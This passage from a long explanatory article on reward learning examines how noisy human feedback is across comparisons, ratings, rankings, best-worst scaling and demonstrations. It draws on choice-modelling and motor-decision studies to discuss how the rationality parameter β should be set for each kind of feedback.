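| A chance of $40 | Safer valued more | Safer valued more |

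Wherever two methods gave opposite results on average, at least half of the participants also reversed their own ordering of the lotteries from one method to the other.

Shubatt and Yang's explanation is that some lotteries are hard to compare with some prices. Suppose people price a lottery by naming the prize that would be equally good if they had a 20% chance of winning it. A 20% chance of $3 is easy to price, because the answer is $3. A 2% chance of $30 is much harder. Any prize below $30 with a 20% chance is smaller but more likely, so no price in that range is clearly too high. People who are unsure tend towards the middle of the range, which is well above $3, so they value the lottery too highly. For an 18% chance of $30, the hard range is the same but a sensible answer is around $27, so the pull towards the middle makes the value too low.

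The participants valued lotteries by making comparisons and never had to name a number. Each row of a list offered a choice between the lottery and one particular alternative, and the row where they switched gave the valuation. This means that comparing is reliable only when the options are similar enough for the person to see which is better. A choice between two very different options may be as hard as putting a price on one of them.

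Shubatt and Yang's model also implies that differences between valuations can still be informative if all the valuations are equally hard to make. For a learner that collects scores, this is a reason to compare the scores of similar things. A lower β would reduce the weight given to each answer, but it wouldn't correct errors that lean in one direction.

### Judging by relation, and scales that move

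Shah and colleagues suggest that people compare two things directly, without scoring each one first. Someone can see which of two circles is bigger without knowing what percentage of the box either one fills, and can hear which of two notes is higher without knowing their frequencies. In the revised figures, scoring did worst relative to comparing on these two tasks. To tell which of two paragraphs has more spelling mistakes, people have to look for the mistakes in both, and on that task the two methods were almost equally accurate. These results fit the explanation, although with so few tasks it is hard to rule out others.

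Ratings also depend on how each person uses the scale. Differences between people in scale use can't explain the errors in the converted scores above, because Shah and colleagues compared each worker's scores only with that worker's other scores. Someone who guesses ten years too high for every photograph still orders the photographs correctly by age. These differences do affect a learner that pools raw scores from many people, and the learner would need separate cut-points for each person to correct for them.

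A rating scale that shifts during the task is harder to deal with. After watching ten terrible routes, Ruth may give an ordinary one an 8, although she would have given it a 5 at the start. In a comparison she judges both routes at the same moment, so a change in her standards affects both. Shah and colleagues mention biases that vary over time as a known problem with scores, but their experiments didn't measure these biases separately.

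### People who rate robots

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) studied ratings in a setting closer to reward learning. Eight people rated short recordings of simulated robots. Seven of them rated an arm reaching for a target and six rated a one-legged hopper, with 100 ratings for each robot. Participants chose how many levels to use, and their choices ranged from four to 12. Some levels contained only one recording.

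People often gave different ratings to recordings that the simulator's own reward function scored about the same. Kharyal and colleagues see this as a sign that people care about things the function leaves out. A participant might prefer a smooth movement to a jerky one that reaches the target equally well. But careless rating would produce the same pattern. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to show people the same recording again or ask why two ratings differ.

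Errors in the human ratings did little harm in Kharyal and colleagues' study. Their method uses only the order of the ratings, and robots trained on human ratings did only slightly worse than robots trained on error-free simulated ratings. Participants also found the task easy, with an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7.

The participants didn't also make comparisons, so the study can't show which task is noisier. Kharyal and colleagues cite a 2024 study by White and colleagues in which people reported less mental effort and more success when rating than when comparing, which goes against the usual view that comparing is easier. One likely reason is that comparing two recordings requires watching both and remembering the first during the second. The time savings that Shah and colleagues found may not carry over to long videos or essays, which can't be compared in a moment like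 two circles on one screen.

### What can agreement reveal about β?

For most pairs of answers from a language model, there is no agreed correct choice to check against. Researchers can still count how often annotators agree with each other. If all annotators want the same thing, make independent mistakes and pick the better answer with probability p, two of them agree with probability:

p² + (1 − p)²

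Suppose two annotators agree on 75% of pairs. If all the pairs are equally hard, the probability p that each annotator picks the better option is about 85%, so β times the gap in reward is about 1.8. Agreement is lower than accuracy because two people disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong.

The same 75% agreement could also arise without any mistakes, if 85% of annotators prefer short answers and 15% prefer long ones. Or half of the pairs could be so easy that everyone agrees, and the other half so close that people effectively choose at random. Shared mistakes can also raise agreement, as when most annotators miss the same invented quotation.

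The taglines are a real example. In the revised figures, workers who compared them disagreed 44% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. If everyone was trying to pick the same best tagline, the formula implies that they were right about 67% of the time. But it is at least as plausible that people like different taglines, in which case a low β would describe the group's combined choices but not any individual's.

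Asking the same person again helps separate noise from differences in taste. If Ruth picks the river path every time and her neighbour always picks the main road, they disagree completely, but neither is noisy. Hey and colleagues repeated their choice questions on different days, which makes it less likely that people were answering from memory.

Agreement on ratings can't be compared directly with agreement on comparisons. Two people who answer at random agree on half of all comparisons but on only a tenth of ratings from 1 to 10. Converting the ratings into comparisons first removes this problem but introduces ties, which are more common when the scale has fewer levels. If someone sorts 100 recordings evenly into four levels, about 24% of pairs are tied, compared with about 7% for 12 levels. Shah and colleagues counted each tie as half an error, which in this example would add 12 percentage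 points to the error rate with four levels and fewer than four with 12, even if every recording were judged perfectly.

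## Are rankings as reliable as single choices?

If Ruth ranks nine routes, the robot learns which route she prefers in each of the 36 possible pairs without asking 36 questions. *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification* (Yan and Yoo, 2014) reports simulations with five options in which full rankings from 100 people revealed the weight of each feature about as precisely as first choices from 300. But the simulated people ordered their least favourite options as carefully as their favourites, whereas real people may lose interest once they have found the best few.

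### One ranking as eight choices

The Plackett-Luce model treats Ruth's ranking of nine routes as eight successive choices, the last of them between the two routes that remain, and usually has the same β for every pick. To find out whether later picks are noisier, researchers can multiply β by a separate scale factor s for each position, with s = 1 for the first pick:

P(kth pick is c) = exp(sₖ × β × r(c)) / [sum of exp(sₖ × β × r(c′)) over every option c′ not yet picked]

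Bradley and Daly (1992), in *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis*, did this with about 300 bus commuters in Stockholm. Interviewers visited them at home and gave them three sets of nine cards, in random order. Each card described a possible bus service. The first set varied the fare, punctuality, travel time and whether passengers had to change buses. The other two sets varied the fare along with features of the bus stops or the vehicles. Cards showing the best and worst possible service lay at the two ends of a metre stick, and the commuters arranged the nine cards between them.

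| Pick | Bus service | Bus stops | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2nd | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 3rd | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 4th | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 5th | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 6th | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 7th | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 8th | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

With a scale factor of 0.24, a person who would choose correctly between two options 95% of the time at the first pick's noise level would choose correctly between them only 67% of the time at the eighth pick's. A learner that used one β for every pick would give far too much weight to the last few.

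The seven extra scale factors improved the log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model fits, by 88, 69 and 117 units in the three experiments. Seven parameters with no real effect would improve it by more than seven units only about 5% of the time. To check that the method wasn't creating the pattern, Bradley and Daly simulated rankings by people whose noise was the same at every position, and fitted the same models to them. The scale factors stayed close to 1, and the log-likelihood improved by only two, three and six units.

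### A change in what people seem to want

Allowing the noise to vary also changed the weights. The table compares some of them with the weight of a 20% fare rise in the same experiment, ignoring signs.

| Feature | Same noise for every pick | Noise varies by pick |
|---|---|---|
| Having to change buses | 0.59 | 1.07 |
| A journey 20% shorter | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| A bus clean inside and out | 0.66 | 1.36 |
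| Destination signs | 0.46 | 0.05 |

With a single noise level, changing buses seems to bother commuters much less than a 20% fare rise. When the noise can vary, it seems to bother them slightly more than the fare rise. Destination signs seem to be worth nearly half the fare rise with a single noise level, but have no clear value when the noise can vary.

The weights can shift because the commuters' early picks determine which cards are left for the later ones. Someone who hates changing buses will place the direct services early, so their choices among the remaining cards provide little evidence of how much they mind changing. Each pick therefore provides evidence about a different mix of features, and a learner that treats careful and careless picks as equally reliable can get the trade-offs wrong.

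The positions differed in more than noise. When Bradley and Daly fitted completely separate weights for each pick, the fit improved by a further 175, 108 and 180 units, with 36, 30 and 42 more parameters. These gains are too large to be due to chance, and doing the same with the simulated rankings gave no significant improvement. The scale factors had improved the fit more per parameter, though. People may apply different standards when they separate two bad options than when they look for the best one, and no value of β can correct for that.

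### Did the commuters really get careless?

The later choices in a ranking may be less noisy than the scale factors suggest. Splitting a ranking into successive softmax choices with the same β is correct only if the random errors follow the double exponential distribution, which Yellott connected to the softmax. This distribution is lopsided, with high values spread out and low values bunched together. Options that remain until the end of a ranking tend to have low random values, so the formula implies that those values lie close together. If the errors follow a bell curve instead, the low values are as spread out as the high ones, and the last picks look noisier than the formula predicts even though the person is no less careful.

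Yan and Yoo demonstrated this with simulated people who ranked five options exactly by their own values, which included bell-curve errors. In samples of 500 people, the estimated scale factors averaged 0.82, 0.71 and 0.63 for the second, third and fourth picks, although nobody had become less consistent. The usual test for inconsistent ranking gave a false alarm in 95% of the samples. *On the Use of Probit-Based Models for Ranking Data Analysis* likewise attributes the apparent unreliability of lower ranks to the softmax formula, and recommends a model with bell-curve errors.

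The Stockholm simulations can't settle the matter, because Bradley and Daly drew the simulated errors from the double exponential distribution, which is the one the softmax assumes. The simulations rule out a fault in the fitting method when the softmax is right, but not an effect of using the softmax when it is wrong.

The shape of the errors may account for much of this fall. For nine options of nearly equal worth, bell-curve errors alone would produce scale factors of about 0.76 for the second pick, 0.56 for the fourth and 0.33 for the eighth, which are not far from the results for bus service. The fall should be gentler when the options differ more, as Yan and Yoo found, and the Stockholm cards differed considerably. The shape of the errors probably doesn't account for values as low as 0.13 and 0.19 in the vehicle experiment, unless the errors there departed further from the softmax's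 assumptions than a bell curve does.

Differences in taste can also look like noise. In *Rank-heterogeneous preference models for school choice*, Awadelkarim, Seshadri and colleagues (2023) studied how San Francisco families ranked kindergarten programmes. They fitted their models to 5,115 families from one year and tested them on families from the next. A model that used a family's higher-ranked choices to predict its lower-ranked ones did much better than a standard model, and even using only the first choice helped considerably. For example, a family that had listed one special education programme was much more likely to list another. A model that ignores the higher-ranked choices treats such a choice as a random departure from what most families want.

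Fitting separate weights for each position mainly improved predictions of the first pick, possibly because fewer families listed enough programmes to provide data on later picks. The lists averaged only seven to ten programmes out of about 150, so even the last pick was one of the family's favourites. These results can't show how carefully people order options they dislike. But they suggest that a learner will overestimate noise if it pools rankings from many people and gives everyone the same reward function.

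People may not rank from best to worst. Liu, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive decision-making strategies in a haptic angle sorting task*, asked 18 blindfolded people to sort five raised angles by touch. When free to choose a method, most looked for the smallest and largest angles first, then worked inwards. Someone who ranks routes this way might be least careful in the middle of the list. In two of the Stockholm experiments, the sixth pick had the lowest scale factor, but the estimates are too uneven to show that the commuters worked from both ends.

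### Using only part of a ranking

Bradley and Daly recommend using only the first three or four picks, estimating a scale factor for each, and checking whether the weights change as more picks are added. They also suggest giving different groups different sets of options, and encouraging everyone to rank the bottom of the list as carefully as the top.

Current reward learning often lacks such precautions. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which learns from an AI model's rankings of robot behaviour, uses the standard successive-choice formula with no separate noise level for each position. Another common method is to break the ranking into pairs and treat each pair as a comparison, as *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. Nine options produce 36 comparisons, but these aren't independent. If Ruth accidentally puts her favourite route last, eight of them are wrong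 at once. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) instead trains language models in a way that allows for errors in the order as a whole.

Comparing several options at once can still be worthwhile. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten expert users compared simulated behaviours either two at a time or through an interface that let them explore and compare groups. The behaviour trained on group feedback earned 60.9% more reward on average, although participants found comparing pairs easier. The interface also helped people find useful comparisons, so this gain doesn't mean each judgement was more accurate.

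### Choosing only the best and the worst

In best-worst scaling, a person sees a few options, usually four, and picks only the best and the worst, without ranking the ones in between. If Ruth picks A as the best of four routes and D as the worst, the robot learns her preference in five of the six pairs, all except B against C. She also chooses the worst route deliberately, whereas in a full ranking it may be the one left over.

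Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared best-worst scaling with ratings. Online workers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. Some rated each term from −4 to 4, while others saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. Both methods used the same total number of annotations, 20 per term, counting each rating or each best-worst answer about four terms as one annotation.

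To measure reliability, Kiritchenko and Mohammad repeatedly split the annotations randomly in half and compared how the two halves ranked the terms. The average correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The difference was much larger for difficult phrases. For positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlations were 0.79 and 0.17 respectively, though there were only 83 of these phrases. When workers rated the same term again, minutes to days later, they gave a different score 37% of the time.

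Best-worst scaling needed 30% as many annotations as ratings did to reach a correlation of 0.95, but each best-worst annotation takes more work. For each term in the list, three best-worst annotations meant reading 12 terms and giving six answers, while ten ratings meant reading ten terms and giving ten answers. Best-worst scaling therefore reduced the number of answers but not the amount of reading. This hardly matters for short words, but watching four robot videos to answer one question could take longer than rating them one by one.

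The high correlations also come from averaging over many workers, and they measure agreement between groups, not accuracy. The study supports best-worst scaling as an alternative to ratings, but it didn't include full rankings or ordinary paired comparisons.

### Do people tire of making comparisons?

Asking one simple question at a time avoids the problems of long rankings, but people may become careless if asked too many. Bradley and Daly tested this with 234 people who travelled between Dutch cities, some by train and others by car. Each traveller answered about 13 questions, choosing each time between two train services that differed in fare, travel time, number of changes and comfort. The first question was a warm-up with an obvious answer, so the second served as the reference point, with a scale factor of 1.

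Answers became less consistent as the session went on. Relative to the second question, the scale factor was 0.74 for the fifth, 0.62 for the 11th and 0.36 for the 13th. A person who would answer correctly 90% of the time at the second question's noise level would do so only about 69% of the time at the 13th question's. Allowing for these changes improved the fit by 56 units with 14 extra parameters.

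Yet the relative weights hardly changed. Travellers seemed willing to pay 11.60 guilders to save an hour when the model had a single noise level, and 11.56 when it had a separate scale factor for each question. Fitting separate weights for every question improved the fit by 33 units with 45 more parameters, which Bradley and Daly describe as not significant. The improvement slightly exceeds the usual 5% threshold for significance, but it is far weaker than the corresponding result for the rankings.

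The weights were so stable because the questions came in random order. A choice between a cheap train and a comfortable one was as likely to come early as late, so tiredness reduced the apparent importance of fare and comfort by about the same proportion, and their ratio stayed the same. If everyone had answered the questions about fares first and those about comfort last, comfort would have seemed less important than it was. Random ordering can't protect a ranking, because the person's own preferences determine which options come up late.

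The fall in consistency may not be due to tiredness alone. The computer stopped when it could work out a traveller's full order of nine services, usually after far fewer than the 36 possible pairs, so it must have skipped pairs whose answers followed from earlier choices. The later pairs were therefore more likely to be close calls for that traveller, which could look like careless answers in a model with one set of weights for everybody. Bradley and Daly found no fall when they replaced the real answers with simulated ones, but they kept the pairs that the real travellers had seen, so this check couldn't detect the problem.

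Daly later returned to the question with two colleagues in *Not bored yet* (Hess, Hensher and Daly, 2012), which analysed five surveys from four countries. People made eight to 16 choices in random order, and no survey showed a clear downward trend in consistency. In one group of drivers in Atlanta, the scale factor rose to 1.23 by the eighth choice, which suggests that they were learning how to do the task. Hess and colleagues think boredom in the Dutch study may have come from seeing the same train services repeatedly.

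A scale factor can be high because people answer predictably, even when their answers don't reveal what they want. In Denmark, the estimate among people who weren't commuting dropped from 1 for the first question to 0.35 for the second. Many had chosen the option on the left the first time, which made their answers easy to predict and so produced a high scale factor. The drop was therefore not due to fatigue.

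Hess and colleagues review earlier studies with mixed results, some of which found that people improved over the first six to ten questions before getting worse. A dozen short questions therefore seem unlikely to do much harm, but longer sessions with videos are more demanding. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of robots that assist people with paralysis, participants watched recordings and compared pairs of robot settings. They completed only about 41 of the 153 comparisons in a full set before the 30-minute limit, and found the task severely tiring. The study measured the burden on participants, not the accuracy of their answers, so it doesn't show whether the later comparisons were noisier.

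## How close to optimal are people when they act or demonstrate?

Suppose Ruth drives the delivery robot home and ends up on the main road. She may not have thought of the river path, or she may have meant to take it but turned too late. The joystick may have lagged, or a van behind her may have left her no time to think. The robot records the same route in every case, and a model with a single β treats all of these errors as the same noise.

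Ruth doesn't have to plan or steer when she compares routes, but she still has to weigh distance against noise and safety. A time limit can hurt her judgement in a comparison too, and a map that leaves out the hills can distort her choice as much as a slow joystick can distort her demonstration.

People may not notice their mistakes in that last step. Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, showed people eight striped patches and asked which way the stripes tilted on average. Fading the stripes and making the tilts more varied reduced accuracy by about the same amount. With faded stripes, participants relied more on a hint about the likely answer, as they should have. With more varied tilts, they relied on the hint less than in the easy version and were overconfident. They seemed to allow for noise in what they saw, but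 not for noise in how they combined it. Ruth has to combine several considerations whether she drives or compares, so this kind of error can affect her comparisons too.

### Pointing next to a penalty

The best-known evidence that people act well comes from rapid pointing experiments that Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy ran in the early 2000s. *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* (Zhang, Daw and Maloney, 2013) describes one of them. Participants had to touch a screen so quickly that they couldn't fully control where their finger landed. Touching a green circle with a radius of 9 mm earned them 100 points. A red circle of the same size overlapped or touched the green one, and landing in the red circle lost them 100 or 500 points. Where the circles overlapped, both amounts counted.

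The best place to aim depends on how unsteady the person is. Suppose a person's touches scatter around the aim point in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4.05 mm in each direction, as in Zhang and colleagues' illustration. The penalty is 500 points, and the edge of the red circle passes through the middle of the green one. If this person aims at the middle of the green circle, 41% of touches land in the red and the person loses about 112 points on average. If the person aims about 7 mm further from the red circle, they gain about 44 points on average.

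Participants shifted their aim in this way. Their winnings ranged from 92.0% to 106.9% of the expected winnings from the best aim point (a lucky run of touches can take someone above 100%). *Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty* likewise found that people aimed away from the penalty whether it was above, below, left or right of the target.

However, these percentages compare people with the best they could do given their own unsteadiness. In the example above, someone with the perfect aim point is 100% efficient but still misses the green circle about 41% of the time, so their demonstrations can include many misses.

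The shift in aim could also mislead a robot. If Ruth's joystick is unreliable, she will keep the robot well away from the river's edge. A learner that assumes she will steer perfectly from the next step on may conclude that she dislikes being near water. The "soft" value that Ghosal and colleagues use allows for later slips, so a learner using it can attribute her caution to the risk of slipping instead. That explanation will be accurate only if the modelled slips resemble hers.

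### Do people know how unsteady they are?

People can win close to the maximum in this game even if they badly misjudge their own variability. Zhang and colleagues simulated a person who wrongly believes that their touches spread evenly over a disc, when in fact most land near the aim point. This person's aim was off by less than 1 mm on average, and their expected winnings were 97.0% of the maximum. Small errors in aim reduce winnings so little in this game that large errors in self-knowledge are hard to detect.

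They therefore tested self-knowledge more directly by training 18 people to hit targets quickly, then showing them pairs of targets, a rectangle and a circle, and asking which would be easier to hit. Everyone's touches scattered more vertically than horizontally, typically by a factor of 1.44, so an upright rectangle should be easier to hit than the same rectangle on its side. Ten participants chose as if they knew roughly how widely their touches scattered, but eight of those ten treated the scatter as equal in both directions. The remaining eight participants' choices fitted a simpler rule of picking the target with the larger area.

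In some other tasks, people clearly failed to make the best plan. Zhang, Wu and Maloney (2010), in *Planning multiple movements within a fixed time limit*, asked people to hit two targets in sequence. When one target was worth more, participants should have spent longer on the movement towards it, but they didn't, even after extensive training. *Motor planning under temporal uncertainty is suboptimal* reports that people timed their movements poorly when moving too early and moving too late were not equally bad, as for a ski jumper near the end of the ramp. In *Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation*, people made fast reaching movements with a pen, and seeing their own variability didn't help them plan better.

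But people sometimes divide their time well. For the doctoral thesis *The optimality of perception and cognition*, Jarvstad (2012) gave six people a mix of easy and hard problems and let them decide how long to spend on each. Most chose times that would earn them at least 90% of the maximum, both when judging moving dots and when doing mental arithmetic. The effect of time pressure on the quality of decisions therefore varies.

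Wolf, Belopolsky and Lappe (2026), in *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk*, write that there is still no consensus on whether people can plan well for their own variability. They asked 120 people to move their eyes quickly to a bar, one half of which earned points while the other half lost them. Both amounts grew towards the middle, so the spot that earned the most points was right beside the one that lost the most. Some participants saw where their eyes had landed and others saw how many points they had scored, either for each movement or as a summary of the last 30. Those who saw their points after every movement came closest to the best aim point and differed least from each other.

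A demonstrator usually gets no score. The robot can't give Ruth one, because it is still trying to learn the reward function. So results from people who practised with points after every attempt probably overstate how well an ordinary demonstrator would plan.

People also misjudge larger movements. Jain, Schweighofer and Finley (2024), in *Aberrant decision-making as a risk factor for falls in aging*, review experiments in which older adults estimated their own abilities, such as the narrowest path they could walk along without stepping outside it. Many overestimated their ability, and those who walked more precisely were no better at judging it. In one experiment with four stepping tasks, the size of people's misjudgment in one task didn't predict its size in another. So a demonstrator may choose a route that would be excellent for someone steadier and then fail to follow it.

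Uncertainty about the world may be even harder to allow for. Aston, Nardini and Beierholm (2023), in *Different types of uncertainty in multisensory perceptual decision making*, had 30 people locate a target from a sound and a cloud of dots. Participants allowed well for their own difficulty in seeing the cloud's centre, but they trusted the centre too much when it was itself an unreliable guide to the target. If the same holds for driving, Ruth will allow for her shaky hand more readily than for the chance that a gate is shut.

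### The same gamble as a movement and as a number

Psychologists have long contrasted people's good decisions about movements with their poor decisions about money, but the two kinds of experiment differ in so many ways that the methods could explain the contrast. A fairer test gives the same people equivalent problems, once as movement tasks and once as choices about money.

Wu, Delgado and Maloney (2009), in *Economic decision-making compared with an equivalent motor task*, matched lotteries with a touching task that offered the same odds. Once researchers know how much a person's touches scatter, they can work out how wide a bar that person would hit, say, 20% of the time. A prize for hitting that bar is equivalent to a lottery ticket with a 20% chance of the same prize. The main comparison used 120 pairs of lotteries with prizes from $30 to $150.

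When the chances were stated, participants acted as if small probabilities were larger than they were and large ones smaller, but they did the opposite when the chances depended on their own movements. They valued the prizes in much the same way in both tasks. Wu and colleagues estimated each person's noise separately for each task, so a difference in noise between the tasks didn't have to show up as a distortion of probability.

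Such a distortion is a systematic bias, and changing β won't remove it. If someone treats a 20% chance as a 30% chance, a learner that assumes they treat it as 20% will overestimate the prize's value to them by 50%.

Jarvstad then ran a similar experiment with three forms of each problem. Eighteen people practised pointing at bars and adding up four numbers under time pressure, with 300 attempts at each. After this practice, a bar of a certain width, or a permitted margin of error in the sum, could stand for a probability of success. Participants then chose between 120 pairs of gambles, each presented once as pointing targets, once as sums and once as stated percentages. They got no feedback on these choices, but knew that one choice would count for real money.

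| Measure | Pointing | Arithmetic | Stated chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the gamble with the higher average payout | about 75% | about 75% | about 75% |
| Expected winnings, as a share of the maximum | about 92% | about 92% | about 92% |

The two rows help explain why people had seemed so much better at movement. Researchers who study movement usually report the share of the maximum winnings that people earn, and 92% looks impressive. Those who study stated gambles usually look for violations of the rules of rational choice, and a person who picks the worse gamble a quarter of the time commits many of them. People can break these rules often without losing much, because they make most of their mistakes when the gambles are close in value.

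The 92% is also less impressive than it sounds. The chances of winning in these gambles ran from 5% to 95% and the prizes from £1 to £54, and in nearly every pair one gamble was more likely to pay while the other paid more. If the pairs were spread evenly over those ranges, someone who tossed a coin every time would earn about 74% of the maximum. On that estimate, the participants missed roughly 30% of the gap between guessing and perfect choice. Jarvstad, Hahn and colleagues (2014), in *Are perceptuo-motor decisions really more optimal than cognitive decisions?*, also warn that comparing performance in this way has limits, even between two movement tasks.

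Jarvstad's results also suggest an explanation for the opposite distortions. When the analysis assumed that participants knew their true chances of success, the distortions differed between the forms, much as Wu and colleagues had found. But participants had also set the target widths they thought they would hit 95%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 5% of the time, and their answers were often wrong. The most common error was to make the targets too wide, which means people underestimated their accuracy. When the analysis used each person's beliefs instead, the choices about pointing and arithmetic showed the same distortion as those about stated chances.

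The experiment also suggests that a person's habits carry over between tasks. Jarvstad could predict someone's choices in one form better from that person's choices in the other two forms than from other people's choices in the same form. In the learning tasks that Eckstein and colleagues studied, by contrast, noise differed more between tasks than between people. The results may differ because Jarvstad's participants solved the same problems each time, with only the presentation changed.

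### A flaw that no β can fit

The softmax may describe both kinds of choice poorly even if they are equally good. Farmer, El-Deredy and colleagues (2015), in *The attraction effect in motor planning decisions*, offered 61 students a safe gamble, with a 70% chance of £20, and a risky one, with a 30% chance of £75. They sometimes added a decoy gamble that was slightly worse than one of these in both prize and probability, then removed it before the students chose between the original two.

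When the decoy resembled the safe gamble, participants chose the safe gamble 70% of the time with stated chances and 73% with pointing targets. When the decoy resembled the risky gamble, those figures fell to 57% and 62%. This shift violates Luce's Choice Axiom, so a softmax with fixed rewards can't produce it at any value of β.

How close to optimal the students seem also depends on the standard used to judge them. The risky gamble paid £8.50 more on average, so by Jarvstad's measure most of their choices were expensive mistakes. But Farmer and colleagues had picked the prizes, after a pilot study, so that people would find the two gambles about equally attractive, and choosing the safer gamble is not a mistake for someone who prefers safety.

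The same problem affects any β calculated from Jarvstad's figures. If we assume a softmax over average payouts and evenly spread pairs, choosing correctly 75% of the time corresponds to a β of about 0.19 per pound, and earning 92% of the maximum to about 0.14. The typical participant in Hey and colleagues' lottery experiment had a higher β, about 1 per pound, but we can't tell from these numbers which group chose more carefully. Jarvstad's participants could win only about a tenth of the stated prizes, so per pound actually at stake their figures become 1.9 and 1.4. Hey and colleagues also allowed for each person's attitude to risk, whereas our calculation for Jarvstad's participants counts caution as noise.

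### Why choosing a target is not a demonstration

In the experiments that matched movements with lotteries, participants didn't carry out the movement they had chosen. They looked at two bars and said which they would rather aim at. That is a comparison between two possible movements, and a person's unsteadiness enters it only as a chance of success. Jarvstad's result is good evidence that people weigh chances and prizes about equally well in both forms, but it says nothing about how much noise the movement itself would add. (Aston and colleagues point out that the two forms also differ in how people learn the probability, since a bar has to be seen and judged while a percentage can simply be read.)

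The original pointing experiments did include the movement, but participants only had to find one good point on a screen. They knew the rewards and had hundreds of attempts to practise. Ruth has to find a whole route, and an early mistake can change which choices she faces later.

Pointing does have one advantage for our purposes, which is that we can convert unsteadiness into β. Suppose the reward of a touch falls by one unit for each square millimetre in the squared distance from the target. A softmax over all the points on the screen then gives a bell curve around the target:

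P(landing at distance d) is proportional to exp(−β × d²), so β = 1 / (2σ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the touches in each direction. For the person with a standard deviation of 4.05 mm, β is about 0.03 in these units. Someone with twice that standard deviation has a quarter of that β. If both aim at the middle of a green circle with no penalty nearby, the steadier person hits it 91% of the time and the other 46%, although neither could choose a better place to aim. A learner that pools their demonstrations and uses one β will give too much weight to the unsteady person's demonstrations and too little to the steadier person's.

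β can also change quickly with practice. Farmer and colleagues had each student make 100 rapid movements towards a bar. The typical standard deviation fell from 21 pixels in the first quarter of these to 18 in the last. By the formula above, β rose by about 36% in a few minutes of practice.

But the conversion depends on the assumed reward. In the experiment by Trommershäuser and colleagues, a touch anywhere in the green circle but outside the red one earned 100 points. A softmax would therefore spread touches evenly over that area, but real touches cluster around the spot the person aimed at. The softmax models a miss as the choice of a slightly worse spot, when the person chose a good spot and failed to hit it.

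### How hard is it to teach a machine?

Pointing at circles is far simpler than most demonstrations. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, studied a task closer to robot teaching. Seventy-two people recruited online taught a program to land a spacecraft between two flags in a simple computer game. They flew the craft themselves with four keys, gave recorded flights a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, picked the better of two recorded flights, and marked the best part of a flight. Each person did all four tasks, in varying orders, with five questions in each.

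Participants in the study by Koppol and colleagues were more confident in their own flights than in their comparisons, and comparing took them longer. This goes against the usual belief that demonstrating is hard work and comparing is easy. They liked flying most and comparing second. The thumbs-up task felt less demanding than comparing, which agrees with what White and colleagues found for ratings. Marking the best part of a flight was the least popular task and felt the hardest.

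While teaching, participants also had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. They reacted more slowly while flying than while giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which suggests that flying took up more of their attention, even though it didn't feel that way to them.

Koppol and colleagues suggest that flying felt easy because people don't think through every possible flight. With four keys to choose from at each moment, there are enormously many, and nobody considers more than a few. A learner that assumes the pilot considered them all will treat an overlooked flight as one the pilot rejected, just as it misread the shopper who never saw the cheap peanuts.

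Another 72 people did the same four tasks with pictures. They typed a one-word caption, approved or rejected a caption, chose the better of two captions, and marked the part of the picture that best justified a caption. They were more confident in the captions they wrote than in their answers to any other task, but they ranked typing third in preference, behind approving and comparing.

This is an unusual comparison of writing with judging, since a one-word caption needs almost no composition. People may also have felt less confident comparing the captions because an image-recognition program had produced them, and it is hard to be sure which of two bad captions is better. With long answers the result could easily differ, because a writer has to find and arrange the facts, while a judge can reject an answer for a single obvious fault.

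Koppol and colleagues measured effort, time and confidence, but not how often people were right. Confidence is a poor measure of accuracy, as the overconfident participants in Herce Castañón and colleagues' experiment show. Someone who lands the craft can also see that they succeeded, but someone who compares two videos doesn't find out whether they chose correctly.

The accuracy of written answers is harder to measure than that of a landing. If Ruth describes the same picture as "library" one day and "books" the next, neither word is a mistake, so self-consistency is a poor measure here, as it is for routes. A fairer test would use independent judges to score what each person wrote, and then score that person's choices between written answers on the same scale of quality.

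## What goes wrong when one noise level is assumed for all feedback?

Whether or not Ruth drives more erratically than she compares, a robot that learns from both tasks has to put a value of β into each formula. Multiplying the probabilities of all her answers, as Jeon and colleagues do, treats her errors as independent and gives:

P(all feedback, given r) = product over every kind of feedback k, and every answer i of that kind, of exp(βₖ × r(cᵢ)) / [sum of exp(βₖ × r(c′)) over every option c′ in the choice set]

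This product is called the likelihood of the reward function r. The robot can look for the reward function with the highest likelihood, or use Bayes' rule to combine the likelihood with its earlier beliefs.

Rewards are often weighted sums of features, such as how quiet and how shady a route is. In that case, differentiating the logarithm of the likelihood shows how strongly each answer pushes the weight of a feature up or down:

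push = βₖ × (amount of the feature in the chosen option − average amount the model expected)

β affects this push in two ways. It multiplies the whole expression, and it also determines what the model expected. If the robot assumes a high β, it expects Ruth to pick the better option nearly every time, so a correct answer changes little and a wrong one changes a lot.

If one route is better than the other by one unit of reward, and the robot has to learn only which one, the log odds in favour of the river path are the sum of β over the answers that favour it minus the sum of β over the answers that don't. With β = 2 for comparisons and 0.5 for drives, four contrary drives cancel one comparison. A robot that assumes the same noise level for both just counts answers, so two contrary drives are enough to overrule the comparison.

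### Two equal preferences that come out unequal

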